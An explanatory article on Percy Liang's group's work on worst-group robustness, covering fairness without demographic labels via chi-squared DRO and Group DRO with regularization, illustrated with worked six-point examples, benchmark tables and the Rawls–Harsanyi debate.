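# Percy Liang on worst-group robustness: fairness without demographics and Group DRO

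## How average accuracy can hide failure on a small group

Worst-group robustness is the goal of making a machine learning model perform well on every group in its data, including the group on which it does worst. Standard training instead minimizes average error, which can stay small even when a minority of people, or a rare kind of example, gets bad predictions most of the time. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has worked on this problem with students and colleagues, and two of their joint papers shaped much of the later research. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a way to protect groups that nobody has labelled. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called Group DRO for cases where group labels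 exist.

The 2018 paper opens with speech recognition. A recognizer may serve millions of users with high overall accuracy and still make systematically more errors on minority accents. Hashimoto and colleagues cite similar findings for face recognition, part-of-speech tagging and automatic video captions. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran three commercial gender classifiers on photographs they collected of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and much worse on darker-skinned women. The *Machine learning* slides from CS221, Stanford's introductory AI course, use the project as motivation.

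A group can also be a type of example rather than a group of people. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers writing training examples for this task tended to use negation words like "never" in contradictions. A model can learn to predict contradiction from these words and score well on average, but fail on contradictions without them. A pattern that predicts the label in most training examples but does not hold in general is called a *spurious correlation*.

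One of the datasets Sagawa and colleagues use is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which a model has to predict whether a person's hair is blond or dark. Of the 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 show blond men. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still have an average accuracy above 99% on the training set.

### Liang's framing, and a grant for AI safety

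In *Surprises in the Quest for Robust Machine Learning*, a lecture in the University of Toronto's 2020/21 series, Liang started from models that do well on average but degrade dramatically when the test data differ from the training data. He listed three settings where this happens: an attacker tampers with the inputs, the world changes, or people care about performance on minority subpopulations. He said his group aimed to develop methods that are provably robust to such differences.

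The surprise in the lecture's title is that "more data" and "bigger models", which work very well for average accuracy, sometimes fail outside the training distribution, according to Liang. The abstract of his April 2020 talk, *Tradeoffs between Robustness and Accuracy*, gives a separate result for each. In work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model, adding training examples can make a model worse even when their labels are correct. For minority groups, making a model larger can lower its accuracy. Liang therefore does not claim in these talks that more data harms minority groups, only that larger models can.

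Liang was also receiving money for AI safety research in these years. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes a grant of $1,337,600, recommended in May 2017 by a funder with a program on potential risks from advanced AI. The money was to support Liang and about three graduate students from July 2017 to July 2021, and he planned to spend roughly a fifth of his research time on the agenda. He expected to start with some of four topics:

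- robustness against adversarial attacks
- verifying that software implements a machine-learning system correctly
- models that know when they are uncertain
- using natural language to tell a system what its goals are

The list does not include fairness between groups. But Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang on some points about which problems were most promising, and chose to leave his research directions relatively open. The 2018 and 2019 teams both acknowledged funding from "an Open Philanthropy Project Award", without saying which one. It was probably the 2017 grant, which covered the years in which both papers appeared. Liang said at the time that general principles from empirically testable work were reasonably likely to bear on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that this effect would be much harder to evaluate than the research itself.

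### Loss, groups and the worst group

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong one prediction is. Under the squared loss, a common choice for models that predict a quantity, predicting 7 when the truth is 4 gives a loss of 3², or 9. Training a model normally means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the average loss over the training examples small. This is called *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, the average over the whole distribution that examples come from. "Empirical" refers to the finite sample that stands in for that distribution.

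A *group* is a subpopulation of the data, such as speakers with a given accent or contradictory sentence pairs without a negation word. The *worst-group loss* is the highest average loss on any group, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any group.

The overall average loss weights each group's loss by the group's share of the data. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the examples and has a loss of 20. Halving that loss lowers the overall average by 0.1. Lowering everyone else's loss by about 0.1 has about the same effect, so the two changes count about equally under ERM. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term *representation disparity* for the resulting combination of a low average loss and a high loss on some small group.

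### Six points and one line

The Stanford CS221 slides contain an example small enough to solve by hand. The slides are unsigned, but Liang taught the material. The course's autumn 2022 schedule lists him for the lecture "Machine Learning II" in the week of 3 October, and a student's notes from that day, *Week 2, Lecture 1* (2022), contain the same six points.

Each point has an input x, a correct output y and a group. Group A has two points, (1, 4) and (2, 8). Group B has four, (5, 5), (6, 6), (7, 7) and (8, 8). The model is a line through the origin, y = wx, and training sets only the slope w. The group is not an input to the model, so the same slope applies to both groups. The group labels are used only to train the model and to check the results.

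Group A's points lie exactly on the line with slope 4. At any other slope the errors are w − 4 and 2w − 8, and the second of these is twice the first. The average of their squares is

loss on A = [(w − 4)² + 4(w − 4)²] / 2 = 2.5(w − 4)².

Group B's points lie on the line with slope 1, and the errors are 5, 6, 7 and 8 times (w − 1). Squaring and averaging gives

loss on B = (25 + 36 + 49 + 64)(w − 1)² / 4 = 43.5(w − 1)².

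No single slope fits both groups, and ERM weights each group's loss by its share of the examples. A third of the points belong to A and two thirds to B, so the average loss is one third of the first expression plus two thirds of the second. Setting its derivative to zero gives 5(w − 4) + 174(w − 1) = 0, so w = 194/179, or about 1.08, which is close to group B's best slope of 1 and far from group A's best slope of 4.

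Now minimize the worst-group loss instead. Between slopes 1 and 4, raising w lowers the loss on A and increases the loss on B. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, at 2.5(4 − w)² = 43.5(w − 1)². Taking square roots and solving gives w of about 1.58, where each group has a loss of about 14.6. (The slides print 15.59 for this figure, which appears to be a slip, since their own data give 14.64.)

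| Rule for choosing the slope | w | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit group B exactly | 1.00 | 22.5 | 0 | 7.50 | 22.5 |
| ERM | 1.08 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 7.29 | 21.3 |
| Give the two groups equal weight | 1.16 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 7.48 | 20.1 |
| Minimize the worst-group loss | 1.58 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.64 | 14.6 |

Moving from ERM to the worst-group rule doubles the average loss, from 7.29 to 14.64. Group A's loss falls by 6.6, but group B's rises by 14.3, and B has twice as many points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much one cares about the worst-off group, which the algebra does not determine.

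The third row of the table, which is not in the slides, gives the two groups equal weight, and the slope barely moves. Being outnumbered is therefore only part of why group A does badly. Group B's inputs are also larger, so an error of 1 in the slope adds 43.5 to B's loss but only 2.5 to A's. For an ordinary weighted average to give a slope of 1.58, group A would need about 81% of the weight, a figure that can't be worked out from the group sizes alone.

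The slides also show how to find the worst-group solution by gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in small steps. Each step adjusts the slope to reduce the loss of only the group whose loss is currently highest. If w starts at 1, group A has the higher loss, so the slope rises. If the slope goes past 1.58, group B has the higher loss, and the next step lowers the slope.

A straight line through the origin cannot fit both groups in the example, so at least one group will have errors. This limit does not carry over to large models. A flexible enough curve could pass through all six points, and both the average loss and the worst-group loss on the training data would then be zero. Sagawa and colleagues ran into this difficulty with neural networks.

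### Preparing for a whole set of distributions

Minimizing the worst-group loss is one case of *distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO. ERM implicitly assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. DRO instead starts with a set of distributions that the future data might follow, called the *uncertainty set*. A model's worst case is its highest expected loss on any distribution in this set, and training picks the model whose worst case is lowest.

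DRO's objective depends on which distributions are in the set. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ERM. Sagawa and colleagues use every possible mixture of the labelled groups, including those made up of a single group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of the worst group, or of several groups tied for worst. Finding the worst of infinitely many mixtures only requires comparing the group losses, and Group DRO amounts to minimizing the largest one.

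In the six-point example, the line with slope 1.58 has an expected loss of 14.6 whatever the future mix of A and B. The ERM line's expected loss could be anywhere from 0.3, if all the future data comes from B, to 21.3, if it all comes from A. But A makes up only a third of the training data, and its share would have to pass about 68% before the ERM line had the higher expected loss overall. Someone who worries only about shifts in the data, and thinks a shift that large unlikely, has little reason to prefer the line with slope 1.58. The fairness argument does not depend on a shift, because group A's members already have a loss of 21.3 under ERM.

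A wider uncertainty set prepares a model for more possible test distributions, but some of them may never occur. One common choice is a "ball" containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Sagawa and colleagues warn that broad sets of this kind can produce overly pessimistic models, which give up performance to guard against implausible cases. They prefer to choose the groups in advance using prior knowledge, such as the fact that negation words are associated with contradictions in the training data.

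That option requires knowing the groups during training, and the two papers differ on whether the developer does. Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example has a group label, although the finished model must make predictions without one. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the developer knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. Online services often do not ask users for sensitive demographic information, and it may be unclear beforehand which demographics need protection. For the six points, this assumption means deleting the column that marks each point as A or B. Nobody can then compute a loss for group A, so any protection for its members has to be based on the six individual losses.

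## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Representation disparity means that, at a given moment, a system's average loss is low but some small group's loss is high. Hashimoto and colleagues also worried that this disparity could grow over time. People who get bad predictions are more likely to stop using a service, and then they supply no more training data. Their group counts for less in the average that the next model minimizes, so that model may serve the group even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues call this feedback *disparity amplification*.

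The paper models it in rounds. In each round, every group keeps some fraction of its users and gains some new ones:

users next round = users now × ν(loss) + b

Here b is the number of newcomers, and ν (nu) is the *retention function*, the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their group's loss rises. The developer then retrains the system on the users who are present, the losses change, and the next round begins. Only the sizes of the groups change from round to round, not the kind of data each group produces.

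### How a small lead grows

Suppose the system outputs a single number. Users in one group want −1 and users in the other want +1. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and the retention function is exp(−loss). ERM outputs the mean of these preferences. If the groups are equally large, the mean is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and each group keeps 1/e of its users, or about 37%, per round. If each group also gains b newcomers per round, it settles at N = b/(1 − 1/e) users, about 1.58b. The fair answer 0 is therefore a *fixed point*, meaning that groups of exactly equal size stay equal.

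Now give the +1 group d extra users and take d away from the other group, with d small. The mean moves to d/N. The +1 group's loss drops from 1 to about 1 − 2d/N, and its retention rises from 1/e to about (1/e)(1 + 2d/N). Its size in the next round is

(N + d)(1/e)(1 + 2d/N) + b ≈ N + 3d/e.

The extra users who stayed contribute d/e to the new excess, and people who stayed because the mean moved toward them contribute 2d/e. The total is 3d/e, or about 1.10d, so the lead grows by roughly 10% per round and doubles in about seven rounds. The calculation uses exact averages, so a larger sample would not stop the growth. In *Distributional Robustness for Uniform Performance*, Hashimoto makes the more general point that minimizing average loss tends to favor the majority however much data there is.

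| Share of +1 group | Output | Loss, +1 group | Loss, −1 group | Users kept, +1 group | Users kept, −1 group | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% | 37% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 53% | 24% | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 78% | 11% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 96% | 4% | 0.36 |

The average loss improves with each row of the table. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that in the 2018 model, a shrinking minority contributes less and less to the average, even as its own accuracy gets worse. A developer who tracked only the average would see steady progress.

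Hashimoto and colleagues also derive a general condition under which a fair fixed point is unstable. For k groups of equal size and equal loss, it compares two quantities. One is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that captures how strongly a shift in the groups' shares changes their losses, by way of the retrained model. The other is k(1 − ν)/(−ν′), where ν′ is the slope of the retention function. The fixed point is unstable if the eigenvalue is larger. In the example, the two groups' losses have slopes of 2 and −2 at the fair answer and the average loss has a second derivative of 2, so the eigenvalue is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The other side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4. Since 4 > 2(e − 1) is just another way of writing 3 > e, the condition agrees with the growth factor of 3/e. (The paper prints 1/2 for the second derivative, which is actually its inverse, but the 4 is right.)

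The fair answer could be stable if users were less patient. With a retention function of exp(−2 × loss), the same calculation would give a growth factor of 5/e², about 0.68, and a small lead would die out. Few people would stay from one round to the next, so the newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers, would keep restoring the balance. With some losses, however, no retention function can make the fair answer stable. Under the absolute distance, for example, ERM outputs the median, which jumps to −1 or +1 as soon as one group is larger.

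### A worst case that covers every large enough group

The remedy has to work without knowing who belongs to which group. Hashimoto and colleagues use DRO with an uncertainty set wide enough to contain every group above a certain size. They measure how far a distribution Q is from the data distribution P with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average over P of (q/p − 1)². Here q/p is how many times as common an example is under Q as under P.

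Let Q be the distribution of a group that makes up a share α of the data. An example can be at most 1/α times as common in the group as in the data overall, so the ratio of these frequencies, q/p, lies between 0 and 1/α. If the group makes up at most half the data, (q/p − 1)² can't exceed (1/α − 1)², and neither can its average. Q therefore lies inside a ball of radius (1/α − 1)² around the data distribution, and the worst expected loss over the ball is at least as high as the group's loss. Reducing this worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the loss of every group of that size or larger. The developer only has to guess a lower limit for the smallest group's share.

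The radius is larger than necessary. For a share α of 10% it is 81, but averaging the squares exactly, instead of bounding each one, shows that a radius of 1/α − 1, or 9, is enough. The larger ball still gives a valid guarantee, but a more pessimistic one.

Searching over all distributions in the ball sounds hard. A standard result turns it into a search over one number, the threshold η (eta). The worst-case loss equals the smallest value, over all η, of

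C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η,

where (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Examples with losses below the threshold drop out entirely, and squaring gives extra weight to those far above it. The constant C grows as the assumed smallest share α shrinks. Hashimoto and colleagues set it to √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1). Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, leave out the factor 2, which is correct for this ball; with the 2, the bound still holds but is looser. For a fixed η, training means minimizing the average squared excess, a small change to ordinary gradient descent. The developer can tune η like any other setting, or find the best value by binary search if the loss is convex.

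The six-point example shows what this does without group labels. Group A has a third of the points, so the radius is (3 − 1)² = 4, and the slope with the lowest worst case is 1.60, compared with 1.58 with labels and 1.08 for ERM. At 1.60, two points tie for the highest loss, at 23.0: (2, 8) from group A and (8, 8) from group B. The objective leaves out the other four. The method balances the two worst-predicted points, which happen to come from different groups, without identifying group A. This guarantees that no group with at least a third of the data has an average loss above 23.0. The actual average losses are 14.4 for A and 15.7 for B.

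A guarantee for one round is of little use if the group then shrinks below the assumed minimum. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore prove a condition under which a group whose share is above a floor stays above it. The group's share of newcomers must also exceed the floor, and the group must keep at least this fraction of its users:

1 − (1 − highest retention of any group) × (group's share of newcomers / floor)

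Suppose no group keeps more than 90% of its users, the floor is 10%, and the group supplies 20% of newcomers. The group then has to keep at least 80% of its users (1 − 0.1 × 2). If it supplied barely more than 10% of newcomers, it would have to keep nearly 90%. A low enough worst-case loss in every round ensures that the group keeps enough users. The authors say the condition is hard to verify in practice. That is unsurprising, because a developer who can't identify the groups can't count their newcomers.

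### The simulation and the autocomplete study

The first test is a simulated classification task with two groups that start with 1,000 users each. One line separates the two classes well in both groups, but the best line for one group alone classifies only half of the other group correctly. Each group gains 1,000 new users per round and loses users in proportion to its error rate, and chance fluctuations determine which group becomes the minority. Under ERM, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most of the ten runs. DRO, set up to protect groups with a share of at least 20%, kept it at about 80%. In a further test, accuracy on the minority was still 75% when that group made up only 1% of the data.

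Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a study with people, in which models suggested the next word while someone typed. They used a corpus of 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They trained ten *bigram* models, which predict a word from the one before it. They trained one with ERM and one with DRO at each of five proportions of African-American English, from 10% to 90%.

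Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then retyped ten tweets with a mouse and an on-screen keyboard, with help from one of the systems. Fifty workers tried each combination of system and dialect, for 1,000 responses in all. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing, which was the measure of retention. The researchers interpolated between the five proportions and used the results in their model of how users join and leave. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 3.7 under ERM and 4.0 under DRO, and the share of users who stayed rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only slightly for the majority dialect.

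These numbers are encouraging, but users' decisions to stay with the service or leave it over time were simulated, because a full online experiment would have been too expensive. The workers also did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. Those who copied tweets in African-American English judged DRO's suggestions to be better, but the effect on actual speakers has to be inferred.

The workers' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what made them happy. This mismatch could matter a lot over many rounds. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that if a fairness rule equalizes something other than what makes people stay, the disparity in representation grows over time.

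### Rawls and Harsanyi on the worst-off

In their 2018 paper, Hashimoto and colleagues draw on the political philosopher John Rawls to justify judging a model by its worst-off group, and they treat predictive accuracy as a resource to distribute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Rawls asks which principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or place in society. One of the principles he arrives at is the *difference principle*, which says that economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. In *A Theory of Justice*, he denies that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few. He also thought such an arrangement would be stable because minorities would consent to it, and Hashimoto and colleagues look for a similar stability in users who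 choose to stay.

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepted the veil of ignorance as a useful device but thought Rawls drew the wrong conclusion from it. He argued that judging every option by its worst outcome leads to absurd choices. Someone in New York who was offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane there might crash, however small the chance. He saw the same problem in the difference principle. Suppose two patients have pneumonia, one of them is also dying of cancer, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Under the principle, the drug would go to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would restore the other to full health. Harsanyi would have people behind the veil maximize expected utility instead, which amounts to maximizing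 average welfare. If loss is a fair measure of harm, this is close to ERM.

The six-point example has the same structure as the antibiotic case. Moving to the worst-group slope harms each point in the larger group more, on average, than it helps each point in the smaller group, so someone who sides with Harsanyi would keep the ERM line. According to Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, the two men's models express different moral ideals, and their disagreement was not really about a technical point of decision theory. Mathematics is therefore unlikely to settle it. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the criticisms of Rawls, including Harsanyi's, and leave the debate to others. Rawls also meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, such as its constitution and its system of property. Word suggestions on a keyboard are not one of these,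 so the argument from Rawls is at best an analogy.

Part of the case against ERM doesn't depend on Rawls, though. Harsanyi held that moral judgments must give equal weight to the interests of all members of society, but repeated ERM averages only over the users who remain. In the table above, the average loss falls from 1.00 to 0.36 partly because dissatisfied users have left, and a utilitarian like Harsanyi would still have to count them.

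### Loose bounds, noise and attacks

A low worst-case loss over the ball guarantees that every large enough group is doing well, but the worst-case loss can be high even when no group is doing badly. Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss. It is loose when a group does well on average but includes badly served members whose share of the population is about the assumed minimum for a group. Training then focuses on those members, which benefits a group that was already doing well.

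The problem is severe for classification errors. With the same minimum share of 10% and radius of 81, once a classifier gets more than 1/82 of the data wrong, about 1.2%, the ball includes a distribution made up entirely of its mistakes, and the worst-case error rate is 100%. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that below that threshold, worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, so DRO on the error rate selects the same classifier as ERM. In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute for the error rate. Hu and colleagues showed that DRO then amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

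They traced the problem to a ball that lets any example gain weight independently of the rest, so they reweighted only whole categories of examples. On a letter-recognition dataset, under the worst reweighting of the classes, the error rate was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for ordinary DRO and 22.5% for the restricted version. But the restricted version needs someone to supply the categories, and the 2018 paper assumes nobody can.

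The 2018 paper partly answers this objection by noting that even a loose bound is valid and showing that the bound can be nearly tight when estimating a median for two groups, one with 10% of the data. In its simulation, which used a smooth loss and a linear classifier, DRO also gave a clearly different result from ERM. The ball may still not resemble the groups that matter in real data, and later evidence is discouraging. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, by co-author Namkoong, reports an analysis of 10,000 DRO models on US census data. The worst-case distribution for a model trained on California did not match the data from real states, and DRO did not reliably improve accuracy in the worst state.

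Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the minorities their method implicitly protects may differ from demographic groups that have suffered historical and social bias, and that it can't enforce fairness toward a named group. They call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

A high loss may belong to someone the model serves badly or to an example with a wrong label, and DRO can't distinguish the two. Suppose someone types 25 instead of 5 as the output for the point (5, 5) in the six-point example. The ERM slope rises from 1.08 to 1.64, but the DRO slope rises from 1.60 to 2.54, far from the best slope for the mistyped point's group. An attacker could exploit this by inserting bad examples that look like a neglected minority. Classical robust statistics would discard such points, and the 2018 paper leaves open whether any algorithm can be both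 robust to them and fair to unknown groups.

Zhai and colleagues first confirmed the problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend (a use that the 2018 paper rules out). Chi-squared DRO did worse than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. It became accurate and stable after they removed the 1,000 worst-fitted of the 5,049 training examples. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hurt DRO badly again but barely affected ERM. At each training step, their method, DORO, sets aside the small fraction of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. On the original COMPAS data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 67.3% to 69.2%, compared with 68.8% for ERM.

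Zhai and colleagues describe this as a positive answer to the open question, but the developer has to guess how much of the data is noise, and the method could discard a minority smaller than that fraction. In some of their runs on CelebA, the fraction was 1%, while the smallest group had about 0.8% of the examples. They also chose their final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and found no satisfactory way to choose a model without such labels.

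## Group DRO and why it needs regularization

With group labels on the training data, a developer can guard against a short list of named groups instead of every subset of examples above a certain size, as the 2018 method did with its chi-squared ball. One badly labelled example counts only as part of its group's average. Sagawa and colleagues form the groups by combining the class label with a spuriously correlated attribute. If a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is either water or land, there are four groups. Group DRO minimizes the largest of the four average training losses.

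Hu, Niu and colleagues had already used this objective for shifts between classes, and Oren, Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang had used it in 2019 for language models whose data come from several sources. The 2019 Group DRO paper added a more stable training algorithm and a study of *overparameterized* models, which are large enough to fit every training example perfectly.

### How the algorithm works

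The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Sagawa and colleagues repeat four operations:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size and the loss is the model's loss on the example.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
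4. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

This example uses the six points from the first section, with a starting slope of 1, equal weights and η = 0.01. If the first draw is (2, 8) from group A, its loss is 36, so A's weight grows by a factor of e^0.36, or about 1.43. Renormalizing gives A a weight of 0.59 and B a weight of 0.41. A draw from B would have changed nothing, because the line with slope 1 fits B exactly. With small enough steps, the average weight on A approaches the 81% needed for the worst-group slope of 1.58, so nobody has to work out that figure beforehand.

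The earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues switched at each iteration to whichever group had the worst average loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm changes the group weights gradually, which also let them prove that, for convex losses, the expected gap from the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but the algorithm behaved well in the experiments and its running time was within 5% of ordinary training.

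### Nothing left to improve

The experiments used three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, the groups combine hair color with gender, and blond men are the smallest group. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word make six groups. The smallest, with 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, consists of pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation word.

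Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained them further with ERM or Group DRO. On Waterbirds, an ERM model had an average error of about 3%. According to their conference slides, its error was 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land.

Group DRO alone does not fix this, because the ERM model had already classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training loss was close to zero in every group, which left almost nothing for either objective to reduce. The 40% error appears only on new images. The *generalization gap*, the difference between performance on training data and on new data, is small on average but large for the rare group. Group DRO's objective contains only training losses, so it does not account for this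 gap.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *regularization*, meaning any restraint that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They tried penalizing the squared size of the network's weights at 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. They also tried early stopping, with one pass over the training data instead of the standard 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

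| Dataset | Training | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
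| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Regularization on its own made ERM worse for the rare groups in both image datasets. A restrained model can't fit every training example, and errors on a small group raise the average loss least. Under the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% even on the training images. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%, and because the penalty had also shrunk the generalization gap, most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Like the straight line through six points, the restrained network has to make errors somewhere, so the choice of objective matters again.

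The paper says that Group DRO did not improve worst-group test accuracy over ERM under standard training. This is true for CelebA and nearly true for MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO was 17 points ahead, and the paper does not discuss the difference. One possible explanation is that many different models have almost zero training loss. The paper's argument shows that the two objectives can't rank these models, but not that the two training procedures arrive at the same one.

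MultiNLI is a different kind of exception. Penalties between 0.01 and 10 gave BERT similar or worse worst-group accuracy than no penalty. Early stopping did help, but it meant training for three passes over the data, the usual recommendation for BERT, instead of the 20 in the "standard" runs. Someone following common practice would thus already have had enough regularization.

### An allowance for small groups

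Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues reasoned that training should aim for a lower loss on groups with a larger expected gap. They replaced each group's training loss with

average training loss on group g + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27, while a group of 3,500 images would get 0.03. The small group then looks worse than its training loss suggests, so the algorithm puts more weight on it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, at a cost of about three points of average accuracy, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4 the correction on Waterbirds was too strong, and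 the larger groups suffered. The same trick would do nothing for ERM, since adding a constant to an average does not change which model minimizes it.

### How much of the gain does upweighting give?

A simpler remedy is *upweighting*, which makes minority examples count for more, usually in inverse proportion to the size of their group. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by drawing from every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method and got these worst-group accuracies, in percent:

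| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, upweighting gives about 87% of Group DRO's improvement over ERM. The remaining differences of 3.4 and 5.6 points are between one and a half and two standard errors, so they are at most weak evidence that Group DRO is better. Group DRO's search also included the size adjustment. Without it, Group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.0% on Waterbirds in the earlier runs, below upweighting's 88.0%, although those runs had less tuning. I find the MultiNLI result more convincing, since Group DRO is ahead by 12.9 points there and upweighting does worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues think upweighting overemphasized the rare group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others. Group DRO adjusts its weights in response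 to the groups' losses, while upweighting weights the groups equally regardless of how hard each is to fit.

Group DRO also differs in theory from minimizing an average loss with fixed group weights. If the loss is convex, there are always fixed weights, like the 81% for group A, for which the worst-group solution minimizes the weighted average, but finding them is as hard as solving the DRO problem. If the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. The paper constructs an example with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

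All of these results depend on having the right groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training on CelebA with the gender label replaced by a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair color, these made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender label and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can evidently tolerate irrelevant attributes and a stand-in for the true one. The test doesn't cover cases where the developer has no idea which attribute is responsible.

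The Waterbirds figures also benefit from an unusual validation set, the held-out data used for choosing settings. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in this set, although the training set is heavily skewed. They could do this because they made the images themselves, and they warn that a skewed validation set would make tuning harder and noisier. A validation set with the same proportions as the training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image would change worst-group accuracy by seven points.

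### Why large models memorize the minority

If a weak penalty hurts the rare groups, a larger model might hurt them too. Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang (2020) tested this with upweighted training in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As width increased, the training error fell to zero and the average test error improved, but the worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, where they trained a simpler classifier on features from a fixed network, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model with zero training error got below 42.4%. This pattern is the basis for Liang's remark about bigger models.

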